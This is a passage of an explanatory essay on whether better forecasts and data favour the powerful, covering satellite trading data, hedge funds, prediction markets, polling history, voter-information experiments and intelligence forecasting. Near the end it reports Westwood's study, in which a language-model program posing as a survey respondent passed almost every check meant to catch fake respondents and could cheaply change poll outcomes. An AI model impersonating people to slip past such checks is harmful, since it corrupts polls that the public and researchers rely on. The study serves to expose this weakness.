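The pictures cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and analysing them cost more. A fund with $50 million on each side of this bet would have made about $2.4 million in three days, before trading costs, while someone with $5,000 on each side would have made $238. When a second company started selling car counts in 2015, investors who could afford both sets were able to make even more.

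Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Katona and colleagues also found that short sellers sharply increased their bets against retailers with emptying car parks in the five trading days before bad results, while individual investors were buying those shares.

Individual investors might have bought these retailers' shares anyway, so the researchers compared the retailers with similar ones that RS Metrics didn't cover. Once coverage began, short sellers became better at anticipating bad results and individual investors became worse. At the other retailers, individual investors' trades had been getting better. The gap between buying and selling prices for the covered retailers' shares also widened around results, so people who traded for unrelated reasons paid more too. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because RS Metrics chose which retailers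 to cover and the usual method of identifying individual investors' trades makes mistakes.

The retailers may have lost out as well. *Is Information Risk Priced?* found that shares more exposed to this satellite advantage later earned higher returns. One explanation is that ordinary investors only buy such shares at a discount because they suspect the seller knows more. The discount protects them somewhat, but a lower share price makes it harder for the company to raise money.

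### Richer investors and bigger companies

Small losses like these could add up to a large difference in wealth. Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2015), in *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*, looked at American households that invest in financial markets. Between 1989 and 2013, the richest tenth's investment income rose from 61 times that of the poorest half to 129 times. They argue that better information technology could explain the increase, even if the technology improved equally for everyone.

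In their model, each investor has a limited capacity K for processing information. After an investor studies an asset, a fraction e^(−2K) of the original uncertainty remains. Suppose this fraction is 50% for a small investor and 25% for a large one. If better computers double both capacities, the fractions fall to 25% and about 6%. Both investors know more, but the large investor's uncertainty has gone from half of the small investor's to a quarter. Grossman and Stiglitz reached a more comforting result because they assumed anyone could pay for the same research. Here investors can't choose their capacities, so improving everyone's computers makes the differences between them matter more.

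Kacperczyk and colleagues fitted the model to American data from the first half of 1989–2012 and tested it on the second half. It predicted that sophisticated investors would earn 2.8 percentage points a year more than the others, and the actual difference was about 3 points. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $32,000 at 4% a year and to about $76,000 at 7%. If investors in the model can also use their gains to increase their capacity, inequality rises even faster. Pessimists about AI tools worry about this feedback loop.

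This is a good fit, but it isn't proof. The paper uses initial wealth to stand in for sophistication, and rich people also differ from poor people in how much risk they take and what fees they pay. Kacperczyk and colleagues reply that such differences wouldn't explain why sophisticated investors moved into the most volatile shares first and then into safer ones. They also find that less sophisticated investors have been retreating from individual shares and actively managed funds, though some of these people may have switched to index funds, which could have been a sensible move.

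Better data has also favoured some companies over others. *Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray and colleagues, 2022) tested how well American share prices predict earnings three years later. It compared companies with high and low prices relative to their assets, after allowing for past earnings and industry. The table shows the difference in later earnings, in cents per dollar of assets, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in price.

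| Type of company | 1960s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Large, high growth | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Large, low growth | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small, high growth | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Small, low growth | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The figures fluctuate from decade to decade, but the long-run trend rises much faster for large, high-growth companies than for the rest. This is probably because an investor who discovers something about a giant company can trade on it with a lot of money, while even an excellent forecast about a small manufacturer may not earn back the cost of the research. Private demand has therefore directed research to the companies people already knew most about.

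*Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms*, by Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, hypothesizes that abundant data makes large companies less risky to invest in, so they can raise money more cheaply than small ones and grow faster. If this is right, better financial forecasts concentrate economic power even when every investor has access to them.

### When everyone learns the trick

Finance researchers regularly publish methods for predicting which shares will do well, so their papers can be used to study what happens when a private advantage becomes public. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 of these methods, taken from 80 studies. They measured how each performed during the period the original study covered, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

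A share-picking method that made $100 during the original study made $74 between the end of the study and its publication, and $42 after publication. The first fall is mostly a sign that some of the original results were flukes. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least $32 of the total fall to investors who read the research and traded on it. Trading volume in the relevant shares rose after publication, as did short selling of the shares that the method predicted would do badly.

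The fall was larger for methods that had looked most profitable and for shares that were cheap to trade. The remaining profits were concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where an investor who spots a pricing mistake may be unable to profit from correcting it. Newer methods seem to fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that the drop in risk-adjusted performance grows by about 5 percentage points with each later year of publication, though partly because newer studies contain more flukes.

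Published research lost much of its value to traders because investors learned the methods. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view that better AI tools benefit everyone. If AI companies sell the same forecasting methods to everyone, those methods should lose much of their value too. But a fund that never publishes its methods may keep its advantage for much longer.

Ordinary savers don't have to join this contest. An index fund buys shares in all the companies in an index, usually in proportion to their size, and doesn't employ anyone to pick winners. Its customers buy at prices that other people's research has helped to correct, without paying for that research. They also avoid most of the traps in the satellite story, because the fund doesn't sell shares in one retailer to buy shares in another the week before they report results. According to The Motley Fool's *Do stocks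 beat prediction markets?* (2026), the S&P 500 index of large American companies has returned 9.98% a year since 1928, before inflation. At that rate, $1,000 becomes $6,703 in 20 years.

So the people who lose most to better-informed traders are those who trade against them, and many of these people could stop trading. That option doesn't help the farmer with one field to sell, since she can't buy the average field. It also does little for people without savings. In the survey that Kacperczyk and colleagues use, only about a third of American households took part in financial markets.

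### The fund that kept its lead

The Medallion fund is the strongest evidence that an advantage in prediction can last. It belongs to Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that, before fees, the fund made an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. With those returns, $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to about $400 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the American stock market.

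Medallion doesn't seem to depend on spectacular forecasts. Robert Mercer, who used to help run Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each trade won or lost $1,000, the average profit would be only $15, but 10 million trades would bring in $150 million. So an improvement in accuracy that a voter or a journalist wouldn't notice can be worth a fortune to someone who can use it millions of times.

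Hardly anyone outside Renaissance shared in the gains from its Medallion fund. The company closed it to outside money in 1993, and Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) says only employees may invest. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts the fund's trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion. Outsiders could buy two other Renaissance funds, which returned 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, while Medallion returned 76%.

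The finance professor Campbell Harvey gave Whyte three likely reasons for its success: cheap trading, employees who stay and so don't take its secrets to rivals, and a refusal to manage too much money. A hedge fund consultant added that in this kind of business, a firm that spends more on researchers, computers and data gains a bigger advantage over its rivals, which is close to the pessimists' account of how a lead grows.

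Medallion's size supports only half of that account. The fund returned more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018. At 29%, $10 billion fully reinvested over those nine years would have grown to about $99 billion. Renaissance instead paid out the profits and kept the fund at around $10 billion, apparently because larger trades would have moved prices against it. The two-firm model with diminishing returns correctly predicted that Renaissance couldn't turn each year's profits into a proportionally larger lead. But it wrongly predicted that a small rival would catch up, and Renaissance kept its lead for decades.

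A limit on the fund doesn't stop its owners from spending their share of the profits on other businesses or on politics, where returns may diminish more slowly.

Harvey predicted in 2020 that machine learning and big data would eventually let rivals work out Medallion's methods. That may still happen, but Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* suggests Renaissance was still doing well in late 2026, although one month is weak evidence.

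### Turning $35 into $2 million

AI forecasting companies are now trying to gain their own advantages in these markets. In July 2026 Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, with bets balanced so that a general rise or fall in share prices wouldn't affect its returns. The founder of another company, Preseen, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Preseen's bot also beat every human in a forecasting contest about financial markets.

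Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again. A second run at the same rate would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money and his AI had already taken it. People with similar AIs were also starting to compete with him.

A skilled human can find a badly priced contract, but it may take hours of research, and she can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. It makes money very quickly at first by exploiting small pricing errors that were too much trouble for anyone else, but then fewer errors remain. The founder's returns therefore fell as his bankroll grew, as Medallion's apparently would have if the fund had grown much larger.

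Wall Street has much deeper markets, so an AI with an advantage there could make far more before running out of opportunities. Established firms seem to be preparing for this. Alexander notes that the trading firm Jane Street is building its own data centre and that the hedge fund Bridgewater keeps trying to hire superforecasters. These are signs of what the firms expect from AI, but they aren't evidence that it has already made them richer.

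An individual can also buy an AI forecast, but like the selfish voter, she may have too little at stake for it to be worthwhile. Suppose an $8 forecast correctly shows that a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 55. If she bets $50, her expected profit before the cost of the forecast is $5, which doesn't cover the $8. A fund that bets $5,000 has an expected profit of $500 before that cost, if it can place the whole bet at 50 cents.

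Profits on prediction markets are very unequal. The Motley Fool examined about 313,000 wallets (traders' accounts) in 210 heavily traded markets on the prediction platform Polymarket in 2025 and found that more than 82% lost money. The top 1% of the winners, roughly 530 wallets, took about 85% of all profits. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which fewer than 2,000 made 67% of the profits. Kalshi told the newspaper that it had 2.9 losing users for every winner in a recent month.

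These figures alone are not enough to conclude that a few experts are taking money from everyone else. Someone who buys a contract at 10 cents on an event with a 10% chance has made a fair bet but will still lose nine times out of ten, so a market full of long-shot bets would have mostly losers even if everyone were equally well informed. The biggest winners might also have won more only because they bet more, and one person can have several wallets.

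Large bettors lose less often. Of the wallets that spent at least $1,000, 73% lost money, compared with 84% of those that spent at least $10. Better information could explain the difference, but large bettors may also choose safer bets. To separate skill from luck, researchers would need to check whether the same accounts keep winning at prices that turn out to be wrong.

The median wallet lost 16 cents, and about 95% finished within $100 of breaking even. Most people therefore win or lose little on a prediction market, and the large sums come from a small minority of users who lose heavily.

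AI can't be the main cause of the inequality in 2025, since the best systems only matched top human forecasters in 2026. But it could make the inequality worse. Alexander expects that skilled humans will no longer be able to make steady money on prediction markets, and that bots will be left competing for the money of careless sports fans. The number of winners could then shrink further, even though the tools had become cheaper.

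### What onlookers learn from prices

Defenders of markets reply that informed traders reveal part of what they know when their trades move the price, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. They see the trader's profit as what the public pays to have scattered knowledge combined into a price, a view that goes back to Hayek.

The reply works best for prediction markets, where the price is already a probability that anyone can use without betting. Even Cassi's AI forecaster checks its answers against these prices. People who lose money on Polymarket are therefore helping to pay for forecasts that everyone else gets free. How useful those forecasts are depends on the question. A good public estimate of the chance of a war could help an airline or an aid agency, but a good estimate of a football score is mostly useful to other gamblers.

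The reply hardly works for the speed race, because the news was public before the race started. Car counts are a harder case. Katona and colleagues found that, on average, prices didn't move towards the coming results any earlier after satellite coverage began. Most of the price change still came when the retailer announced its results. Short sales were a small part of all trading, and the public could see figures on them only twice a month, after a delay. So at first, individual investors lost money without getting better prices in return. In later years, as more investors bought this kind of data, prices began to reflect the information sooner.

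The evidence from oil markets is more encouraging. Satellites can estimate how much oil is in storage, but only when the sky is clear. Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon (cited by Katona and colleagues) found that the price of crude oil reacts more to official figures on US oil inventories after cloudy weeks than after clear ones. In clear weeks, traders had apparently already moved the price in the right direction. Anyone watching the price therefore benefited from the satellite images without buying them, but got the information only shortly before the government published it.

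The best reason for caution comes from Farboodi and colleagues, who estimated how precise investors' private information was and how much somebody could learn about a company from its share price alone. For large, high-growth companies, the precision of private information rose about 22-fold between the 1960s and the 2010s. The precision of what somebody could learn from the price fell by four-fifths, because prices also moved more for reasons unrelated to the company's earnings. These estimates depend on their model and cover only news about individual companies. When they included news that affects the whole market, they found that prices had become more informative over time, so investors may now learn more about the economy from a share price, though less about the company itself.

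An informative price benefits society only if somebody makes a better decision because of it. Farboodi and colleagues cite a review by Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, who concluded that more accurate prices don't always lead to better use of resources. A company that sees its share price fall may cancel a bad project, or it may already know what the traders have just found out. A retailer, for instance, can tell that its own car parks are empty without the satellite images that traders use.

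A retailer's employees and suppliers might not know that its shops were losing customers. A falling share price would be some warning, but share prices fall for many reasons, and employees and suppliers couldn't identify the reason from the price alone. The fund with the pictures would know which shops had lost their customers, while a cashier deciding whether to look for another job would have to guess.

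## Whether polls and voter information strengthened the public

Politicians buy opinion polls, much as investment funds buy satellite pictures, to learn something before their rivals do. But newspapers also publish polls, and voters can read them. If knowledge helps the public restrain the powerful, there should be some sign of it after ninety years of polling.

### Two million postcards

Before the American presidential election of 1936, the Literary Digest, a weekly magazine, mailed mock ballots to about 10 million people. Nearly 2.4 million sent them back, and the magazine predicted that the Republican, Alf Landon, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won with 61%. George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley questioned far fewer people but chose them to resemble the electorate, and their predictions were much closer. According to Time's *Polls on Trial*,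 Roper's estimate was the best.

*“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) shows that Gallup was mostly wrong to blame the magazine's mailing list for its failed forecast, though textbooks still repeat his explanation. Most of the names came from telephone books and car registrations, so the list left out many poor people. But Lusinchi reanalysed a 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received and returned one of the ballots, and found that about 54% of those with a car or a telephone had voted for Roosevelt.

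The bigger problem was who replied. Of every 1,000 people on the list who favoured one of the two main candidates, about 566 preferred Roosevelt and 434 preferred Landon. But about 102 of the Roosevelt supporters returned their ballots, compared with 136 of Landon's, many of whom were eager to show their dislike of Roosevelt's policies. The magazine underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 percentage points, of which Lusinchi attributes 5.9 to the list and 13.7 to the replies. His figures are rough, because the 1937 survey wasn't a random sample and he had to reweight it.

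Gallup wanted his polls to represent the people who voted, so he deliberately interviewed fewer women, black people and poor people than their share of the population. The first scientific polls of the public therefore underrepresented people who already had little power.

### People who don't write letters

Pearson's *Roots of Public Opinion Research* quotes Gallup as saying that polls would help "speed up the process of democracy". An election shows which candidate people prefer, but little about what they want the winner to do. Gallup called a survey a "sampling referendum", and he and the other polling pioneers hoped leaders would hear from the public all the time instead of once every few years.

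In *The Citizen as Respondent*, the political scientist Verba (1996) argues that a government can't respond to people it doesn't know about, and that it hears mostly from those with the money, time and skill to contact it. In his American data, about 90% of professionals with advanced education said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with around 5% of workers in lower-status jobs who had only finished high school. In a good survey, researchers approach people directly, including those who would never write to a politician, and give each person's answers the same weight.

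Verba compares pensioners on Social Security with families on AFDC, which was then the main cash benefit for poor families with children. The families were more than twice as likely to have had serious trouble getting food, housing or health care in the past year. But the pensioners were three times as likely to have been politically active about their own benefit. A congressman who judged by his mail would have thought the pensioners had the more urgent problem.

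Polls can also test a lobby group's claim to speak for other people. Sudman (1982), in *The Presidents and the Polls*, describes a 1943 argument in which opponents of farm subsidies said that farmers didn't want them. The psychologist Hadley Cantril surveyed more than 2,000 farmers for Roosevelt and found that many knew very little about the government's programme. Much later, polls found that even gun owners disagreed with the National Rifle Association. This gave the association's opponents a useful argument but didn't overcome its power.

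Verba concedes that although answering a survey is free, running one is expensive, so rich campaigns and interest groups have more say over when to ask, what to ask and which results to publish. The wording of questions also matters. When Gallup found that 72% of Americans opposed a tax cut that would increase the national debt, President John F. Kennedy replied that they might have answered differently if Gallup had described it as a way to prevent a recession.

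Verba doubts that surveys can do much about political inequality, but he rejects the complaint that they turn leaders into followers. Without polls, he says, weak leaders would still follow opinion, but it would come "more likely from the better parts of town".

### Private polls for presidents

Presidents had private polls almost from the start. The historian Holli describes how Emil Hurja, a Democratic Party pollster, worked on Roosevelt's campaigns in 1932 and 1936. From 1940, Cantril also gave Roosevelt figures on whether Americans wanted to help Britain in the war. Roosevelt had him repeat the questions to follow the trend, and stayed ahead of public opinion, but not too far ahead.

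Cantril wrote that Roosevelt read the reports as a general reads intelligence before a campaign. As far as Cantril knew, Roosevelt never changed his goals because the public disagreed. He used the polls to persuade people faster. Sudman considers this the right way to use polls, which is easy to agree with when the goal was to help Britain against Hitler, but a president with worse goals could use them the same way.

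A good poll is also useless to a president whose officials ignore it. A 1960 survey of Cuban cities found that 86% of people supported Fidel Castro, and copies went to the White House and the State Department. The next year Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, hoping that Cubans would rise up and join it. Sudman suspects that the report got lost when the administration changed, or that officials buried it because they didn't like its findings.

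Kennedy's 1960 campaign had made fuller use of polling. Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, found that his policy positions were related to the results of his private polls. They argue that he mainly wanted to influence how voters judged him as a person, rather than to respond to their policy views. He could do this through what psychologists call priming, in which people give a subject more weight in their opinion of a candidate if he keeps talking about it.

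Kennedy also took an unpopular position to improve his image. Fewer than a quarter of Americans wanted more defence spending in 1960, according to Friedman (2022). Kennedy promised a military build-up anyway, because his advisers thought it would make him look strong and his opponent, Richard Nixon, look complacent.

President Nixon tried to hide his polling operation from Congress. He and his chief of staff understood that poll results affected how legislators voted. The Republican National Committee and private donors, some of them secret, paid for the surveys. So the White House knew things about public opinion that neither Congress nor the public knew.

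The best figures come from Ronald Reagan's archive. Druckman and Jacobs (2007), in *Segmented Representation*, compared his private polls with his public statements. They scored the statements from 1 to 5, with 5 the most conservative, and matched them with polls taken at least a month earlier.

On domestic policy, Reagan's statements moved with general opinion, becoming about 4% more conservative when the public's views became 10% more conservative. But he gave some groups more weight than others. On taxes, government spending and Social Security, his statements followed the views of high earners much more closely than those of the general public. On crime and family values, Baptists were the only group with a statistically significant influence. On defence spending, he moved towards the views of Republicans and away from those of Democrats and independents.

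Surveys can give every citizen an equal voice, as Verba hoped, but they also let politicians see which citizens they can safely ignore.

### Choosing words or choosing policies

According to Murray's *Private Polls and Presidential Policymaking*, Jacobs and Shapiro later argued more broadly that presidents since the late 1970s have used private polls to manipulate or reassure voters in the centre while giving their core supporters the policies they want. In *Who Governs?*, Druckman and Jacobs use the archives of Johnson, Nixon and Reagan to argue similarly that presidents mostly ignore ordinary citizens on policy and listen to rich and well-connected insiders, while steering the public's attention towards personality.

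Some of Reagan's behaviour fits this well. When polls showed strong opposition to his policy in El Salvador, he stopped drawing attention to the subject to protect support for his economic programme. But the study of his statements can't settle the matter, because it measures what he said and not what his government did.

Presidents have also been fairly bad at this kind of manipulation. In 1971, as the public turned against a military operation in Laos, Nixon made seven major television appearances in six weeks, but his approval rating fell to a new low. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson commissioned private polls to prove that he was still popular, then decided not to run again, partly because of their results. Sudman concludes that a president's popularity depends in the end on whether his policies work.

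There is evidence that policy follows opinion. Page and Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

However, leaders may have caused some of those changes in opinion themselves. Rich and poor people also often want the same thing, so a policy can match what most people want even if most people had no influence on it. The political scientist Martin Gilens looked at the two groups separately and found that American policy responded much more to the rich. Polls may still have made an unequal system somewhat less unequal, but nobody can observe the United States without polls to check.

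### Selling a poll before the public sees it

Traders want to know public opinion early too. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, a poll by the British company YouGov sent the pound down sharply. Traders then offered YouGov several times what newspapers paid for a poll if it would tell them the next result 30 to 60 minutes before publication. They didn't care whether the poll was right, since the news would move the market either way. YouGov refused, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Brexit Short*, an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 people, nearly all unnamed.

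Hedge funds stood to gain more from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. British broadcasters normally announce an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, when voting ends at 10 p.m. They decided not to run one for the referendum because they had no comparable earlier vote to base it on. At least a dozen hedge funds bought private exit polls.

In Britain, publishing an exit poll to "any section of the public" before voting ends is a crime. After its finance chief consulted lawyers, YouGov decided that one hedge fund wasn't a section of the public but that several might be. For the 2016 Brexit referendum, it sold a private exit poll to a single fund, reportedly for about $1 million, and gave Sky News a public one for free. Both polls showed Remain winning, and Sky announced the result of its poll, 52% to 48%, just after 10 p.m.

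Both polls were wrong, but a fund could still profit from the private one. If it knew what the public was about to hear, it could buy pounds before the announcement and sell them afterwards, when the price rose above $1.50. YouGov's founder denies that the company sold the poll for this purpose and says the client didn't know what Sky would broadcast.

Another company, Survation, sold several funds an exit poll that correctly pointed to Leave. By 5:28 a.m. the pound had fallen to $1.32. Anyone who sold £10 million at $1.50 and bought it back at $1.32 made $1.8 million, at the expense of people who had trusted the free polls.

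Two funds that had bought exit-poll data, Rokos and Brevan Howard, made more than $100 million and $160 million respectively in a day. It is hard to tell how much of this they owed to the polls. Crispin Odey says his firm, which made about $300 million, didn't buy an exit poll. *The behaviour of betting and currency markets* (Auld and Linton, 2018) found that the currency market was slow to react even to the official results as each area declared them, so a trader with a good model could have profited from public information alone.

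This was mostly what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge. Everyone would know the result by breakfast, and learning it a few hours early helped nobody vote or govern better. The arrangement also created a conflict of interest, because an accurate private poll is worth more when the public polls are wrong. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Polling Data and Market Abuse* reports that the head of Britain's financial regulator said market abuse rules don't stop pollsters from supplying polling data to selected traders before voting ends. Research Live's *FCA considering additional guidance on hedge fund polling* adds that he was considering new guidance but not new rules.

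### What happens when researchers supply the information

Experiments can show more clearly whether information restrains politicians, because the researchers decide who gets it. Butler and Nickerson ran one in New Mexico and reported it in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). Before a special session in 2008, they surveyed more than 10,000 residents about a spending proposal. They paired similar members of the state's 70-member lower house and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the results for their district. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

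So the legislators hadn't already known what their voters thought, and at least some of them cared. But this was one vote in one state, and the researchers delivered the figures when the members needed them. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had much less success with an online dashboard of constituents' opinions. Only 11% of the 2,346 legislators they invited opened it, and those who did were no better than the others at judging what their constituents thought.

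In 2003 Brazil's government began choosing towns by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared towns audited before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt towns audited afterwards. When auditors reported two violations before the election, the mayor's chance of re-election fell by about 7 percentage points, or 17%. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. Where the auditors found no corruption, radio coverage helped the mayor.

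The Metaketa project then tested whether this sort of result was typical. Research teams planned seven similar trials in six countries and agreed in advance how they would combine the results. Shortly before an election, they told randomly chosen voters how well their politicians had performed. The Indian trial didn't go ahead. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning et al., 2019) pooled the other six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. On average, neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on how people voted.

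One possible explanation is how the news arrived. A leaflet from a stranger informs one voter, while a radio report can make the news common knowledge across a town, and opposition candidates can repeat it for weeks.

A later experiment in Mexico, reported in *Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It used paid Facebook advertisements about irregularities in how towns had spent public money. Governing parties with few or no irregularities gained 6 to 7 percentage points in the areas the advertisements targeted. The effect was larger where the advertisements aimed at 80% of a town's voters than where they aimed at 20%, and it spread to neighbourhoods the campaign hadn't targeted.

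The content of the information also matters. If voters already assume that their mayor steals, a report of only two violations may improve their opinion of the mayor. They may also have nobody better to vote for, or care more about jobs and clinics. In the Brazilian Metaketa trial, people said in a survey that they would punish a corrupt mayor, but those who learned about a real one didn't do so when they voted.

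Voters may not be the main restraint on mayors. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in a Brazilian town by about 8%. They attribute most of that reduction to mayors' fear of legal punishment rather than of losing an election. Similarly, Friesen and Riedl found that judges did more than protesters to block attacks on democracy. Information seems to work best when it reaches someone with both a reason and the power to act on it.

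### Reading public opinion with AI

AI makes it much cheaper to find out what people think, or at least to produce a figure that appears to show it. A program can summarise millions of social media posts. A language model can also answer a questionnaire as if it were, say, a retired farmer in Ohio, and a researcher can repeat this for a thousand invented people in a few minutes. Even a tenants' association that could never hire a pollster could afford this, which would weaken one of Verba's main objections to surveys.

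But the Literary Digest had 2.4 million replies and still got the election wrong. A tool that analyzes 10 million posts covers only people who post, who may differ from everyone else as Landon's supporters did. The people Verba worried about, who have urgent needs and little time for politics, are probably the easiest for such a tool to miss.

Simulated respondents have a similar weakness. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to imitate people from a large American survey. Its answers were close to the real ones on average, but they varied too little from person to person and changed with small differences in wording and with the month they were collected. Newer models may do better, but they can still only guess at an opinion from what other people have written, while an interviewer can hear about a problem nobody has written about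 yet.

AI may already be good at predicting which messages will persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. A campaign could use such a model to test a hundred versions of a slogan overnight. If simulations are good at comparing slogans but poor at finding neglected needs, they will help politicians more with wording than with policy.

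Cheap AI can also spoil the polls that everybody else relies on. Many pollsters now pay people who sign up to answer questions online. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that poses as one of these respondents. It passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or fake respondents. In seven national polls before the 2024 American election, 10 to 52 fake replies, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

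A rich campaign that stopped trusting online polls could send interviewers to people's doors. The tenants' association would probably have to keep using cheap online polls, and might never find out that some of the respondents weren't people.

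## What governments did with better intelligence forecasts

American governments have had several chances since the 1950s to make their intelligence forecasts clearer and more accurate, and they passed up most of them. This counts against the pessimists' view that the powerful will seize every advantage in foresight. But governments can also keep good forecasts secret or publish only the parts they like, which is a problem for optimists who expect better forecasts to benefit everyone.

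### "A serious possibility"

North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 surprised the US government, and the CIA set up an Office of National Estimates to avoid being caught off guard again. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) describes how Sherman Kent joined the office from Yale and became a legend at the agency.

In March 1951 the office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department planner asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, and the planner was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay the CIA originally kept secret.

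Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to assign numbers to words for likelihood. Their first scale had 11 grades, which was more precise than their evidence justified, so they cut it to five.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

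Some offices pinned the table to the wall, but some colleagues laughed at it or opposed it. Kent called his opponents the "poets". They thought his numbers made language falsely precise, and that a loose phrase such as "may well" could give a useful hint when the evidence was thin. They also said many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote, and Kent admitted this was true. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate. In a later preface to the essay, the CIA says his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

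Vague wording in forecasts can do damage. In 1961 American military planners put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the report said afterwards that he had meant "not too good". A leader who already wants to go ahead can interpret such a phrase as support, and if the plan fails, nobody can prove the author wrong.

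### How accurate are the analysts?

Most intelligence organisations don't track whether their forecasts come true, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). This hurts analysts as well as the public. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that critics judge American agencies by a handful of famous failures, and nobody has the records to tell whether that is fair.

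Canada is an exception, thanks to Alan Barnes, who ran a government team of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. He made them record the numerical probability behind each phrase, much as Kent had wanted. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of the team's forecasts from about six years. In 94% of these, excluding the few at exactly 50%, the analysts had judged the actual outcome more likely than not. They were also well calibrated, so events they gave a 75% chance happened about 75% of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers. In Policy Options, Mandel attributes this to pressure to get the important forecasts right.

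Psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2014) suspected in *Judging political judgment* that many of the questions were easy. Almost all the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and over half earned a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where it hardly ever rains, will score better than an equally skilled one in St Louis. They add that the Brier score gives all events equal weight, so an analyst whose only error was about a third world war would still have an excellent average.

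The study is good evidence that these analysts judged their own certainty accurately, but weaker evidence that they could forecast events far ahead. The team also left the numerical probabilities out of the reports it sent, so a minister who read "almost certain" had to guess the odds the analyst had written down.

### Volunteers against spies

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, paid five teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events. Each year the teams asked thousands of volunteers roughly 100 questions, on subjects such as the oil price, clashes in the East China Sea and who would be running Zimbabwe. Every day the teams sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator. The benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a control group, whose members worked alone and without training.

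The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its volunteers received a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards.

The project assigned people to different conditions at random, so it could tell what helped. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit training with a gain of about 10% and working in teams or markets with another 10%. A better way of combining the forecasts added 35%. The project's formula gave more weight to people with good records and then made the result more extreme. In its simplest form, it turns an average forecast of p into

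pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

If a is 2.6, an average of 70% becomes 90%. This adjustment makes sense when people have different evidence. If one person says 70% because of troop movements and another says 70% because of a leaked speech, someone who knew both facts should be more confident than either of them. If they had both read the same article, the formula would produce an overconfident forecast.

Each year, the project also put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. These superforecasters stayed ahead the next year, so they hadn't just been lucky.

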